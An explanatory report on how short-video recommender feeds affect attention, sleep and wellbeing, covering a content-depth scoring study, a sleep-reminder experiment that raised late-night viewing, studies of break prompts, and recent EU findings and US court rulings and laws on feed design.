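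A better test would show each participant 60 short videos that TikTok had picked for them, either in TikTok's order or in a random one. Everyone would swipe for ten minutes and then do the colour-word task. If memory fell equally in both groups, the order would probably not be the cause. Researchers have already shuffled TikTok's lists with a browser extension, as described earlier, but they asked people how engaging the session was and didn't test their memory.

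Shuffling still leaves everyone with videos picked to suit them. To test the selection too, researchers could put participants in pairs and randomly assign each pair either to watch their own videos or to swap. Over many pairs, the videos in both conditions would be similar, but only participants who kept their own would see videos picked for them. The researchers could also limit how often half the people in each condition can switch videos, to test whether personalisation matters when the pace is the same.

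People skip more when videos bore them, so over ten minutes a personalised feed might cause less switching than a random one and harm memory less. It could still take up more of their time if they went on to watch for an hour. Researchers comparing the two feeds would therefore have to record every swipe and let some participants decide when to stop. They would need about 250 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.25 standard deviations.

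### Scoring videos for depth

A feed could also affect concentration through the kind of videos it selects. Deng, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Content Depth Matters in Short-Video Recommendation*, propose a Content Depth Score, which rates how much a video offers viewers to think about:

| Level | What the video mainly does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Evokes emotion, humour, spectacle or atmosphere |
| 1 | States an isolated opinion or label |
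| 2 | Explains a single idea |
| 3 | Shows how to do something |
| 4 | Explains causes or how something works |
| 5 | Weighs evidence or competing explanations |
| 6 | Builds a general principle or model |

A language model rated the depth of about 150,000 videos from their captions, categories and transcripts. On a smaller set that five people also rated, the model's level matched their combined judgement exactly 78% of the time. Because it works from text, it can miss depth that is mainly visual. When the researchers score a list, they count videos without enough text to judge as 0.

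To score a list of recommendations, Deng and colleagues divide each video's level by 6 and take the average:

list depth = average of (level ÷ 6)

A list with levels 0, 0, 3 and 1 scores (0 + 0 + 0.50 + 0.17) ÷ 4, or about 0.17. A second version gives more weight to videos near the top, with tenth place counting 29% as much as first. These weights fall much more steeply than in the Reddit experiment, where people picked the tenth post about two-thirds as often as the first, though the right weights for a video feed could be different.

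The researchers then trained 13 published recommenders on a week of viewing records from 10,000 people. Each recommender picked 20 videos per person. The training data left out the videos each person went on to interact with. The researchers measured engagement as the share of these videos that appeared among the 20 picks.

| | Hidden videos found | List depth |
|---|---|---|
| The 13 recommenders | 1.6–2.7% | 0.067–0.076 |
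| Random selection | 0.02% | 0.066 |

The recommenders were roughly 100 times better than chance at finding videos people would interact with, but their lists were hardly any deeper than random ones. On the full dataset, all 13 scored slightly above random selection for depth, though four scored slightly below it on a smaller sample. These scores don't really support Deng and colleagues' conclusion that the systems tend to favour shallow videos. The lists were shallow mainly because most of the available videos were. The study tested research systems on old records, so it doesn't show how deep TikTok's or Kuaishou's recommendations are.

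Deng and colleagues compare the score with human ratings and past viewing, but not with viewers' concentration, satisfaction or mood. They cite Tang and colleagues' meta-analysis as evidence that continuously watching shallow videos may affect wellbeing, but that research measured how much or how compulsively people watched, not how deep the videos were.

The scale also doesn't test accuracy, so a well-argued but false theory about investing could reach level 6. A comedy sketch that cheers someone up gets 0. Ranking by depth might make people think more, or it might just bore them. In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, adding stories from reliable news outlets made people's experience slightly worse.

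## A sleep reminder that increased late-night viewing

Platforms often respond to criticism of their feeds by reminding people to take a break or go to bed. In spring 2022, one of China's largest short-video platforms tested videos in which celebrities urged viewers to sleep, and late-night viewing went up. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, argue that the reminders gave the recommender more information about what people liked.

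### One extra video after 1 a.m.

The platform has more than 400 million daily users. It shows a typical user about 400 videos a day, and the user watches about 120 of them for at least five seconds. For the campaign, 28 actors, singers, comedians and other celebrities recorded clips, generally under 30 seconds long, telling viewers in a friendly way that it was late and time to sleep.

The experiment ran from 29 April to 6 May 2022. The platform randomly assigned 10% of its users to a treatment group and kept the usual ranking for everyone else. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the software added a small constant to the ranking scores of the reminder videos for the treatment group:

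score = usual score + boost

The boost made a reminder more likely to appear but didn't guarantee it. Once someone had received a reminder, the software switched the boost off for them. The campaign therefore added at most one boosted video to the roughly 3,200 that a typical user would see over the eight days.

Luo and colleagues analysed 200,000 people who used the app on the first day, half from each group. In the treatment group, 18.48% received at least one reminder, compared with 2.26% of the control group, who received it through the ordinary ranking.

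During the campaign, the treatment group spent 14.75% more time on the app between 1 and 5 a.m. than the control group, and 2.18% more time overall. For a typical user, who spends 1.8 hours a day on the app, 2.18% is about 2.4 minutes a day. These are intention-to-treat estimates, so they include the many people who never saw a reminder. Among those who saw one only because of the boost, late-night use rose by an estimated amount equal to about 93% of the average user's late-night use. But these people were all on the app after 1 a.m., so they probably already watched more than average at that hour, which would make the increase smaller relative to their own habits.

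The campaign had no detectable effect on people who stayed off the app at night, or on time spent watching live broadcasts, which the feed's ranking doesn't control. The effects on the rest of the app lasted after the boost ended:

| Period | Late-night use | Overall use |
|---|---|---|
| Campaign | +13.82% | +2.07% |
| 1 week after | +6.93% | +0.86% |
| 4 weeks after | +4.95% | +0.94% |
| 6 weeks after | +4.80% | +0.85% |
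| 8 weeks after | +3.60% | Not significant |

The campaign figures differ slightly from the earlier ones because this analysis uses weekly totals. The effect on late-night viewing is clear in every week. The effect on overall use after the campaign is less certain, since only three of the eight weekly estimates are significant at the 5% level.

### The inaction zone

Suppose the recommender underestimates how much someone likes celebrity videos. It shows them few, so it collects little data that could correct the estimate. The campaign then shows them a celebrity video that the usual ranking would have left out. If they watch it to the end, the recommender raises its estimate and begins to suggest more celebrity videos and related material, and the new estimate remains after the boost ends. Luo and colleagues call this forced exploration.

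Their model also explains why ordinary viewing might not correct the mistake. After each period, the software combines its old estimate with the new evidence:

new estimate = (1 − w) × old estimate + w × new evidence

The weight *w* is higher when the evidence is more informative. Changing the feed takes work, such as retraining, so the platform does it only if the new estimate differs from the old one by more than a threshold. The inaction zone is the range of new estimates close enough to the old one that the platform leaves the feed unchanged.

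In this invented example, someone would watch most if 60% of their feed were celebrity videos, but the software's estimate is 20% and the threshold is 15 percentage points. In an ordinary week, the person sees few celebrity videos, so *w* is 0.25 and the new estimate is (0.75 × 20) + (0.25 × 60) = 30%. This changes the estimate by only 10 points, so the feed stays at 20%. During the campaign, the person's responses are more informative, so *w* is 0.5 and the new estimate is 40%. This 20-point change is above the threshold, so the feed moves to 40%, and it stays there after the campaign.

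In the model, the feed's fit to the person is 1 − (preferred share − actual share)². In the example, the fit rises from 0.84 to 0.96, and the person watches more.

The example also exposes a weakness, because the feed would change without any campaign if the software kept its revised estimate of 30%. A second ordinary week would raise that estimate to 37.5%. The zone can hide a preference for long only if the software discards small revisions or if ordinary viewing reveals almost nothing about the preference. Luo and colleagues present the threshold as a simplification and did not measure it on the platform.

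### Did the feed learn about celebrities?

The researchers couldn't observe the recommender's estimates, so they looked for signs of learning in what it showed people. During the campaign, celebrity entertainment made up about 2.06% of the videos in the treatment group's feeds instead of 2.03%, a relative increase of 1.46%. Its share was still 0.58% higher over the next eight weeks. Games gained 3.85%, anime 2.19% and sports 1.20%, while books lost 2.42% and current affairs 1.83%. In general, the categories that gained most had already been common in the feeds of people who liked celebrity videos.

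This supports the idea that the recommender changed what it showed. Whether it had detected an interest in celebrities is less clear, because games gained more than twice as much as celebrity entertainment and kept the whole gain afterwards. The ranking also depends on the time of day, so people who stayed up later may have received a different mix for that reason. The two groups had similar demographics and usage before the campaign, but the paper doesn't report whether their feeds had the same mix of videos.

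A second piece of evidence is the conversion rate, the share of recommended videos that people played. It rose in almost every category, including by 1.18% for celebrity entertainment. If the reminders had worked as adverts for celebrities, the rise should have been largest for celebrity videos and similar material, but Luo and colleagues found no significant pattern of that kind. They conclude that the recommender became better at choosing videos within each category. However, a general increase in people's willingness to keep watching would produce much the same result, and the researchers acknowledge that they can't fully exclude it. They point out that people who were more willing to keep watching should also have watched more live broadcasts, but someone who wants a few more short clips in bed may not want to watch those.

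The third piece of evidence compares people by how much celebrity content they were getting before the campaign. The recommender should learn least about people whose feeds already had plenty of it. The table shows how much the campaign changed the celebrity share of each group's feed.

| Celebrity videos before the campaign | Change in their share |
|---|---|
| Most (top fifth) | −0.05% |
| Second fifth | +1.13% |
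| Middle fifth | +1.71% |
| Fourth fifth | +0.62% |
| Fewest (bottom fifth) | +0.62% |

The pattern fits the theory, but the differences between the groups are not statistically significant. The explanation for the bottom groups is also unconvincing, because Luo and colleagues suggest that the recommender had already learned that these people had little interest in celebrities, while the theory assumes that it learns little about people's interest in content it rarely shows.

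Celebrity content wasn't especially rare either. The average person in the control group got about eight celebrity videos a day, and even the bottom fifth got roughly three. One more probably wouldn't reveal so much, unless viewers responded unusually to a celebrity speaking directly to them at 2 a.m.

### Novelty, persuasion and habit

Novelty could explain part of the increase. A famous person unexpectedly saying goodnight might amuse people enough to keep them awake. The reminder might also have persuaded people that late-night viewing was enjoyable, despite its message. Luo and colleagues argue that either effect should fade after the campaign and shouldn't change recommendations across dozens of categories. About half of the late-night effect did disappear within a week, so a temporary reaction could explain some of it, but the half that remained is harder to explain this way.

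Habit is a stronger alternative explanation, because someone who stays up late one week may find it easier to do so the next. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026) reports a field experiment in which people paid to use social media less kept using it less after the payments stopped. Changes in use can therefore last even when they don't begin with a change to the ranking. Luo and colleagues reply that habit would make people repeat their old viewing patterns, not change the mix of videos they watch. This reply relies on the evidence from the feeds, which is weaker than the evidence on usage.

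The reminders may also have increased viewing by improving people's opinion of the platform, which would not require any change in the ranking. University of Mississippi's *Efforts to Reduce TikTok Screen Time Often Increase Usage* (2025) describes research in which TikTok's reminders and time limits led people who were less sceptical of advertising to use the app more, apparently because it seemed more authentic.

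Spillovers between users may also have biased the results. The recommender learns from everyone's data, so the treatment group's responses could have changed the control group's feeds, making the groups more alike and the measured effect too small. Luo and colleagues therefore treat their estimates as lower bounds, but they think the bias is limited because only a tenth of users were in the treatment group.

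The randomised comparison is strong evidence that the campaign increased use. The recommender probably contributed to the part of the increase that lasted, but the experiment doesn't show how much, or that a hidden taste for celebrities was the reason.

### Prompts outside the feed

Reminders can also be interruptions rather than recommended videos. In *Can't Stop*, Meinhardt, Dragic and colleagues (2026) tested three kinds of interruption on 104 people over seven days. After 15 minutes of continuous scrolling on TikTok, Instagram, Facebook or YouTube Shorts, an app showed a pop-up suggesting a break, slowly covered the screen with dark spots, or made the phone vibrate more and more strongly. People stopped after a median of 7 seconds with the pop-up, 28 seconds with the vibrations and 56 seconds with the spots.

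After the pop-up, the median break lasted 4.3 hours. But the app recorded only sessions that reached 15 minutes, so people may have scrolled for shorter periods during these breaks. The study also had no group without interruptions, so it can't show how many people would have stopped anyway. People who didn't act on the pop-up quickly tended to rate it as less effective.

Interrupting people before they start scrolling has produced larger changes. The Danish Competition and Consumer Authority's *Disrupting Social Media Habits* (2025) reports an experiment with 269 teenagers aged 13 to 17, who used social media for an average of 3 hours and 19 minutes a day. After a two-week baseline, the researchers randomly assigned them to one of three prompts for four weeks:

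| Prompt | Change in daily use |
|---|---|
| Wait six seconds each time they open an app | −36% |
| Say how long they plan to stay, with a reminder when time is up | −31% |
| Answer questions about their reasons and feelings every fifth time | Little change |

Use hardly changed in the third group, so a general decline over those weeks probably doesn't explain the reductions in the other two. Teenagers who had to wait opened apps 59% less often but stayed 40% longer each time. The gap between their last use at night and their first the next day grew by about 15 minutes, and by about 16 minutes in the planning group. That gap is closer to a measure of sleep than anything in the Chinese experiment, although the teenagers may have spent the extra time awake. Their reported wellbeing didn't change.

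Simple time limits have worked less well. TikTok's 60-minute prompt barely reduced teenagers' use. Allyn and colleagues report that a TikTok executive described the company's separate "break" videos as useful for talking to policymakers but "not altogether effective". The Association for Psychological Science's *For Young Adults, Limiting Social Media Use Doesn’t Improve Well-Being* describes four studies in which researchers asked young adults to limit their use. Of 346 people with a limit of 30 minutes a day, only 10% kept to it for even one week. In the fourth study, with a limit of an hour and daily reminders, use didn't fall significantly compared with the control group. None of the studies found a difference in wellbeing, but so few people kept to the limits that the results are weak evidence about the effects of a real reduction.

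Limits can work better when people set them themselves. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song also found that an app for setting personal time limits substantially reduced use. So bypassing the ranking doesn't guarantee success. A simpler explanation that fits the evidence is that prompts work best when they make people pause before opening an app or when people want the limit. None of these studies compared the same message inside and outside a ranked feed.

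Prompts outside the feed can also change the data a recommender learns from. For example, a six-second wait might lead someone to open TikTok less often but stay longer. None of these studies tested how such changes affected people's recommendations.

### Testing the message, the celebrity and the learning

The treatment group in the Chinese experiment got both a message about sleep and a video of a celebrity, so the experiment can't separate their effects. A follow-up could show some people the celebrities talking about something else, some a plain sleep reminder, and some neither. If the celebrity videos increased late-night use even without the sleep message, the problem would be the appeal of the videos rather than the reminder to sleep. There is weak evidence that the message worked for people who hadn't used the app at night in the week before the campaign. Among them, late-night use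 was about 2.4% lower in the treatment group, though this could easily be chance.

A platform could test whether the recommender's learning causes the increase by showing two groups the same reminder and leaving one group's responses out of the training data. It would also have to leave out the extra viewing that follows, or the recommender could learn from that instead. *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms* (2023) examines ways to stop two versions of a recommender from learning from each other's data, such as training each only on data from its own group. The same approach could limit spillovers between groups in tests of wellbeing features.

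A bedtime alarm outside the feed would be another useful comparison. In *Self-control and Uninstallment*, Hickman, Hoong and Tang (2022) registered a trial on a large video-sharing platform that compares prompts to set a bedtime alarm with prompts to set a usage reminder, shown after 20, 60 or 120 minutes of use in a day.

Any such test should continue for weeks after the prompt ends and measure sleep. Luo and colleagues had only usage records, so they don't know whether people slept less or felt worse. Some may have been awake anyway and watched the app instead of doing something else. Others may have been asleep while the app recorded them as watching, as can happen with Netflix's autoplay, because the app replays a video until the viewer swipes. Sleeping viewers can't explain the whole increase, because people also played more videos in most categories.

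A platform that judged the campaign only by usage would count it as a success. Luo and colleagues suggest that companies could use similar campaigns to find unmet demand, though they acknowledge that this conflicts with the aim of getting people to bed.

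## Courts and regulators: decisions on feed design in Europe and the United States

Regulators and courts, as well as researchers, are now examining whether time limits, reminders and "not interested" buttons do enough to protect users. In 2026 the European Commission, which enforces EU rules on the largest platforms, issued preliminary findings against TikTok and Meta over the design of their feeds. In the United States, juries ruled against Meta and YouTube. The Commission assesses whether a company properly assessed and reduced a foreseeable risk, while a civil jury decides whether a claim is more likely true than not. Neither process establishes cause in the way a randomised experiment can.

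### What European law requires

The European cases are based on the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022), or DSA. Its strictest duties apply to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population, according to the European Board for Digital Services' *Report on systemic risks and mitigations* (2026).

Under Article 34, these platforms must assess the "systemic risks" they pose at least once a year, and again before they launch any feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks. The risks include "actual or foreseeable" harm to minors and to public health, and serious consequences for people's physical and mental wellbeing. Platforms must consider how their recommender systems contribute to these risks. Because the harm only has to be foreseeable, the Commission can act without proving that a feed has made any particular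 person ill.

Article 35 requires platforms to take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against those risks, with particular attention to fundamental rights. It lists changing the recommender as one option. The law sets no ranking formula and no maximum number of similar videos, so a platform that finds teenagers getting long runs of diet videos can choose its own remedy, as long as it works.

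Article 38 also requires platforms to offer at least one version of each recommender that doesn't use profiling, the automated processing of personal data to predict things such as someone's interests or behaviour. A list of the most popular videos in a country would normally qualify. Platforms can still make the personalised feed the default, and the experiments with chronological feeds give little reason to expect switching to make people happier. The case for this rule depends more on giving people a choice than on any known benefit to their wellbeing.

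The three findings below are preliminary, which makes them closer to charges than to verdicts. The company can examine the Commission's file and reply in writing, and the Commission consults the European Board for Digital Services. The Commission may then issue a non-compliance decision with a fine of up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover. A case can also end with binding commitments from the company. Bot Mutiny's *TikTok For You Feed Breaches DSA, EU Finds* (2026) reports that the Commission closed its inquiry into TikTok's advertising transparency this way in December 2025.

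### TikTok's addictive design

The first finding, on 6 February 2026, concerned TikTok's infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and highly personalised recommendations. According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), TikTok had not adequately assessed how these features could harm users, disregarding signs of compulsive use such as how much time minors spend on the app at night and how often people open it.

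The Commission also considered TikTok's safeguards too weak. People can easily dismiss its screen-time tools, and parents need time and skill to set up its parental controls. The Commission wants TikTok to change the app's basic design, for instance by phasing out infinite scroll, introducing effective breaks (including at night) and adapting the recommender.

Its evidence came from TikTok's risk assessments, internal data and documents, the company's answers to questions, published research, and interviews with experts in fields such as behavioural addiction. The announcement says that a constant supply of new content shifts the brain into "autopilot mode", which may lead to compulsive behaviour, but it names no studies. It also treats ranking and format as parts of one design. The Netflix experiment supports the narrower claim that autoplay lengthens sessions, but not that it causes addiction.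 The public evidence is better for the criticism of TikTok's screen-time tools, since the company's 60-minute prompt cut teenagers' use by only a minute and a half a day.

TikTok called the findings a "categorically false and entirely meritless depiction of our platform", according to *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). Stokel-Walker puts the possible fine at 6% of the turnover of TikTok's parent, ByteDance, which reportedly hoped for sales of up to $186 billion in 2025. At that level of sales, the maximum would be about $11 billion, although the Commission has to keep any fine proportionate to how serious the breach was and how long it lasted.

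Outsiders can't yet check much of this. In March, Verfassungsblog (2026), a constitutional law blog, noted that the Commission hadn't published its findings and that the press release didn't identify the articles TikTok had allegedly breached.

### Instagram and Facebook

The European Commission made much the same case against Meta on 10 July. *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026) alleges that Meta failed to assess the risks of autoplay, infinite scroll, notifications and personalised recommendations. It also alleges that Meta disregarded information about minors' use at night and about how optimising formats such as reels and stories could lead to excessive use.

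The Commission relied on the same kinds of evidence as in the TikTok case. It found that users can easily dismiss Meta's time-management tools, including those that are on by default for teenagers, and that the parental controls work only for parents with enough technical knowledge and time. It also found that tips and links on a separate "safety centre" page were not enough.

It wants Meta to turn off autoplay and infinite scroll by default, introduce effective screen-time breaks and make its recommender "less engagement-oriented". These changes are slightly more specific than those it asked of TikTok. A default can have a large effect even if users can change it, as with autoplay on Netflix.

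Meta disagreed with the findings. Its spokesman, Ben Walters, said they didn't properly take account of Teen Accounts, which the company introduced after the investigation began. *EU tells Instagram, Facebook to change addictive features or risk fines*, a Reuters report by Foo, says these accounts let parents block Instagram at night and cap daily use at 15 minutes. A cap set by a parent could do more than a reminder that a teenager can dismiss, but it still depends on parents, which was the Commission's complaint. Meta's reply gives no figures on how many parents use these controls or how much they reduce use.

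Meta faces a fine of up to 6% of its turnover. Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission vice-president responsible for technology, told Reuters that the Commission will issue a non-compliance decision unless Meta changes its design.

Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026) calls the legal basis for the Commission's finding "contestable" and argues that the finding makes more sense as a strategic and symbolic move. One difficulty is that Article 34 doesn't list addictive design as a risk, so the Commission has to show that it threatens something the article does cover, such as minors or mental wellbeing. This is possible, but evidence of heavy use won't be enough on its own.

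### TikTok's rabbit holes

The finding of 6 November is the most closely related to ranking. In *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach*, the European Commission alleges that the feed recommends more of whatever a user interacts with, even when the subject is sadness, isolation or body image. It also alleges that TikTok did not adequately assess this risk or do enough to reduce it.

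Officials told reporters that the case against TikTok was the first time EU regulators had directly challenged the engagement-based recommender of a major social media platform. They said they had analysed about 20,000 videos with psychologists, psychiatrists and experts in system design (Martin, 2026, *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'*). They chose videos that were legal and within TikTok's rules, including some from trends such as "what I eat in a day", to examine the effect of repetition. They also obtained internal documents and data, but said they had not needed the exact algorithm.

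Researchers can show without seeing the code that a feed concentrates on a theme, as the audits with automated accounts did. Officials also asserted that this worsens people's mental health, which is much harder to show. The Commission is keeping its testing methods secret so that platforms can't game them, but this also prevents independent researchers from judging how well the tests support either claim.

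More is publicly known about the alleged failure to assess the risk, because TikTok publishes its assessments. *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) examines the 2025 report. In that report, TikTok acknowledges that repeated exposure to what it calls "Concentrated Content" may harm wellbeing even if every video complies with its rules. But TikTok rates this risk only as part of a broad category that also covers excessive use, social comparison and dangerous challenges. It rates the category as medium-high risk before its safeguards and medium after them.

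The lower rating rests partly on the number of videos TikTok removed for breaking its rules on suicide, self-harm and dangerous challenges. Isola points out that this is the wrong measure, because dispersion, TikTok's method of spacing out similar videos, applies to material that the rules allow. TikTok could remove every prohibited video and still show someone forty permitted ones about dieting in a row. To find out whether dispersion works, TikTok would have to count how often users get such runs and how long they last. The report also doesn't specify how much repetition TikTok tolerates, and it measures user controls by how many people use them, not by what happens to their feeds.

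The Commission believes that dispersion doesn't reduce repetition enough, that refreshing the feed helps only briefly, and that the "not interested" button stops working after a while. In their audit, Kaplan and colleagues found that the button often worked better than skipping but sometimes failed to keep a topic out of the feed.

TikTok called the Commission's statements "fundamentally inaccurate" and said they misrepresented its platform and its commitment to safety. It said it gives users "direct and intuitive control" over what they see. Reuters' *EU charges TikTok over harmful algorithmic 'rabbit hole' effects* (2026) reports that a fine of up to 6% of ByteDance's turnover could follow next year, and that the Commission is still investigating rabbit holes on Facebook and Instagram.

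TikTok may have better evidence than it has published. Martin describes the case of Chase Nasca, a 16-year-old American who took his own life in February 2022 after seeing a stream of videos about sadness and suicide. According to an internal review reported by Bloomberg, he was in a control group of about 10% of users from whom TikTok withheld changes designed to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. One death can't show what difference those changes would have made, but if TikTok chose the group at random, comparing it with everyone else could show how well the changes reduced exposure, and perhaps whether they reduced harm. Researchers outside the company have had no way to make that comparison.

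### What the November demand would do to a ranking score

The European Commission wants TikTok to rely more on what users explicitly say they want, stop basing recommendations on viewing time, and make its controls more accessible (Chan, 2026, *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules*, Associated Press). It also wants TikTok to test the algorithm regularly, according to Bot Mutiny.

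The invented example below shows what the first two could change. A user has pressed "not interested" on diet videos, asked for more pottery and expressed no opinion about comedy, so stated preference is −1 for diet videos, 1 for pottery and 0 for comedy. The first score weights a like at 1, each second of viewing at 0.01 and stated preference at 0.1. The second doubles the weight of stated preference to 0.2. The third returns it to 0.1 but leaves out viewing time.

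| Video | Expected seconds | Chance of a like | Stated preference | Score at first | Stated preference doubled | Viewing time removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diet | 40 | 0.05 | −1 | **0.35** | 0.25 | −0.05 |
| Comedy | 25 | 0.08 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.08 |
| Pottery | 15 | 0.06 | 1 | 0.31 | **0.41** | **0.16** |

At first, the diet video ranks first even though the user has rejected the subject, because 40 seconds of expected viewing outweigh the rejection. This is what the Commission means when it says that the algorithm puts viewing time above a user's choice to see less of something. Either change moves the pottery video to the top.

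For someone who has never pressed a button, all three stated preferences are 0, so their weight makes no difference and the diet video leads with 0.45. But removing viewing time drops it to last place, with 0.05. Only a few percent of users on most platforms use such controls, so giving more weight to stated preferences would probably do little for most people unless TikTok also got many more of them to say what they want.

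TikTok could remove viewing time from the score but still use a person's viewing history to predict which videos they will like. Someone who lingers on diet videos could then keep getting them because the system predicts a high chance of a like. The demand to disable viewing time as an "indicator" seems broad enough to cover this, but the published wording doesn't settle it. The treatment of likes is also unclear. The Commission complains that TikTok treats both watching and liking as signs of interest, but its examples of changes single out only viewing time.

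The change would leave TikTok with little information about people who only watch, because viewing time is the one response it gets to every video. The feed might then show these people more of whatever is generally popular. The closest test of the idea is the Twitter simulation by Milli and colleagues, in which ranking by stated preference reduced anger in the feed, but nobody has published a test of this change on TikTok.

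In September 2026 the Commission proposed the KIDS Act, which would ban recommendations to children that rely solely on engagement. Officials told Martin and other reporters that the TikTok investigation had inspired this rule. The first score in the table would arguably comply because it also includes stated preference, but it still puts the diet video first. Dittmer (2026), in *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media Design Change?*, argues that real reform needs binding rules, not quick fixes. The diet video example suggests that such rules would have to specify what the feed must achieve as well as which signals it includes.

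### The American verdicts of March 2026

In the United States, most cases about feed design have instead claimed that a company injured someone or misled consumers. On 25 March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in a case brought by a 20-year-old woman known in court as K.G.M. She said she had become addicted to Instagram and YouTube as a child and that this had damaged her mental health. TikTok and Snap, the company behind Snapchat, had settled before the trial.

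The plaintiff's lawyers blamed features such as infinite scroll, autoplay and notifications. The jury awarded $3 million in compensation, holding Meta responsible for 70% and YouTube for 30%, and added another $3 million in punitive damages. Both companies disputed the verdict, and Google, which owns YouTube, said it would appeal.

To succeed in a negligence claim in California, a plaintiff must show that the company failed to take reasonable care and that this failure was a substantial factor in causing the harm, though not necessarily the only or main one. Jurors decide whether this is more likely than not, and at least nine of the twelve must agree. The jury in this case judged whether several features together had harmed one person, so its verdict can't show how much of the harm came from ranking or how often the same design harms other users.

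A day earlier, a jury in New Mexico had ordered Meta to pay $375 million in civil penalties for breaking the state's consumer protection law. The state accused Meta of misleading the public about how safe its platforms were for children, including the danger from sexual predators. Narayanan's testimony about the name "meaningful social interactions" came from this trial. Liability under the law depends on how a company treats and informs consumers, so the penalty does not measure how much harm the feed did. Meta said it would appeal.

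Foo reports that in June 2026 Meta failed to block claims by 29 state attorneys general that Facebook and Instagram are addictive to children. The claims can go forward, but the court has not decided whether they are true. TikTok has reached a settlement in Alabama, though European officials told Martin that it "does not go as deep" into the recommender as their own case does.

### California's law on personalised feeds

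California's SB 976, passed in 2024, prohibits platforms from giving minors an "addictive feed" without a parent's consent. The term covers feeds of user-generated material that choose or order items using information about the user or the user's device, whether or not anyone is addicted to them. There are exceptions, such as search results and posts from accounts the user has asked to follow. TikTok would therefore need a parent's consent to show a minor its For You feed, but not to show a chronological feed of accounts the minor follows.

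Platforms must also limit minors to one hour a day on a personalised feed by default, and only a parent can change the limit. This is stricter than the reminders that teenagers have been able to dismiss. Because the law restricts both ranking and time, researchers would find it difficult to tell which restriction was responsible if teenagers' wellbeing improved after it took effect.

NetChoice, a trade group whose members include Meta and Google, challenged the law as a violation of free speech. In September 2025 the Ninth Circuit, the region's federal appeals court, let most of it stand but blocked a requirement to hide like counts from minors by default. The judges considered that this requirement restricted particular content and that the state had failed to justify it under the strictest constitutional test. They did not decide that every personalised feed lacks protection, because that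 may depend on how each one works. In August 2026 a ruling on SB 976 held that personalised feeds are not protected speech.

### Can a state regulate the design without regulating speech?

The platforms object that choosing and ordering other people's speech in a feed is an editorial decision, like a newspaper's choice of what to put on the front page. A state that can forbid one ordering might favour another for political reasons. Teenagers also have a right to receive information, and some find useful things in their feeds that they would not have searched for, as did the TikTok user who got a diagnosis of ADHD after seeing videos about it.

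In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a platform engages in expression when it compiles and orders posts according to its own content standards. The majority did not decide whether the same is true of a feed that responds only to how users behave, without applying such standards. In a separate opinion, Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether an algorithm that shows people whatever it predicts they will like expresses any idea of the company's.

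Platforms often answer claims of harm by saying that the feed only reflects what users want. This puts them in an awkward position, because the more automatic the process is, the less it resembles an editor's judgement. Real feeds combine automatic prediction with editorial judgement. YouTube predicts what people will watch and also demotes "borderline" videos, so its order reflects both its users' behaviour and its own views about quality.

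Whether a feed counts as speech strongly affects how much justification a state needs to regulate it. If a feed isn't speech, the state generally needs only a rational reason. If it is speech but the law applies regardless of content, the state has to show an important interest and avoid restricting much more speech than necessary. A law that singles out particular content usually has to pass a much stricter test, as the rule on like counts did. None of these tests requires the state to measure a feed's effect on wellbeing in standard deviations, but weak evidence of harm makes a restriction harder to justify under the stricter tests.

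A separate law, Section 230, protects platforms from liability for what other people post. In both disputes, the platforms' opponents reply that design can cause harm whatever the posts contain. In the Los Angeles trial, jurors could consider features such as infinite scroll but could not hold the companies liable for the content of the videos. Judges have differed on which design claims Section 230 blocks. In 2023 the judge overseeing the federal lawsuits about young people's use of social media ruled that it blocked claims about using algorithms to promote addictive engagement, but not claims about weak parental controls.

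The distinction between design and content is clear for autoplay, which can start the next video whatever its subject. It is less clear for rabbit holes. To space out videos about sadness, a platform must first decide which videos are about sadness, so an American law requiring this would probably count as regulating content. A ban on using viewing time to rank videos would be easier to defend because it would apply to every subject equally. For the same reason, it would also make the feed worse at finding harmless videos that people enjoy but would not think to search for.
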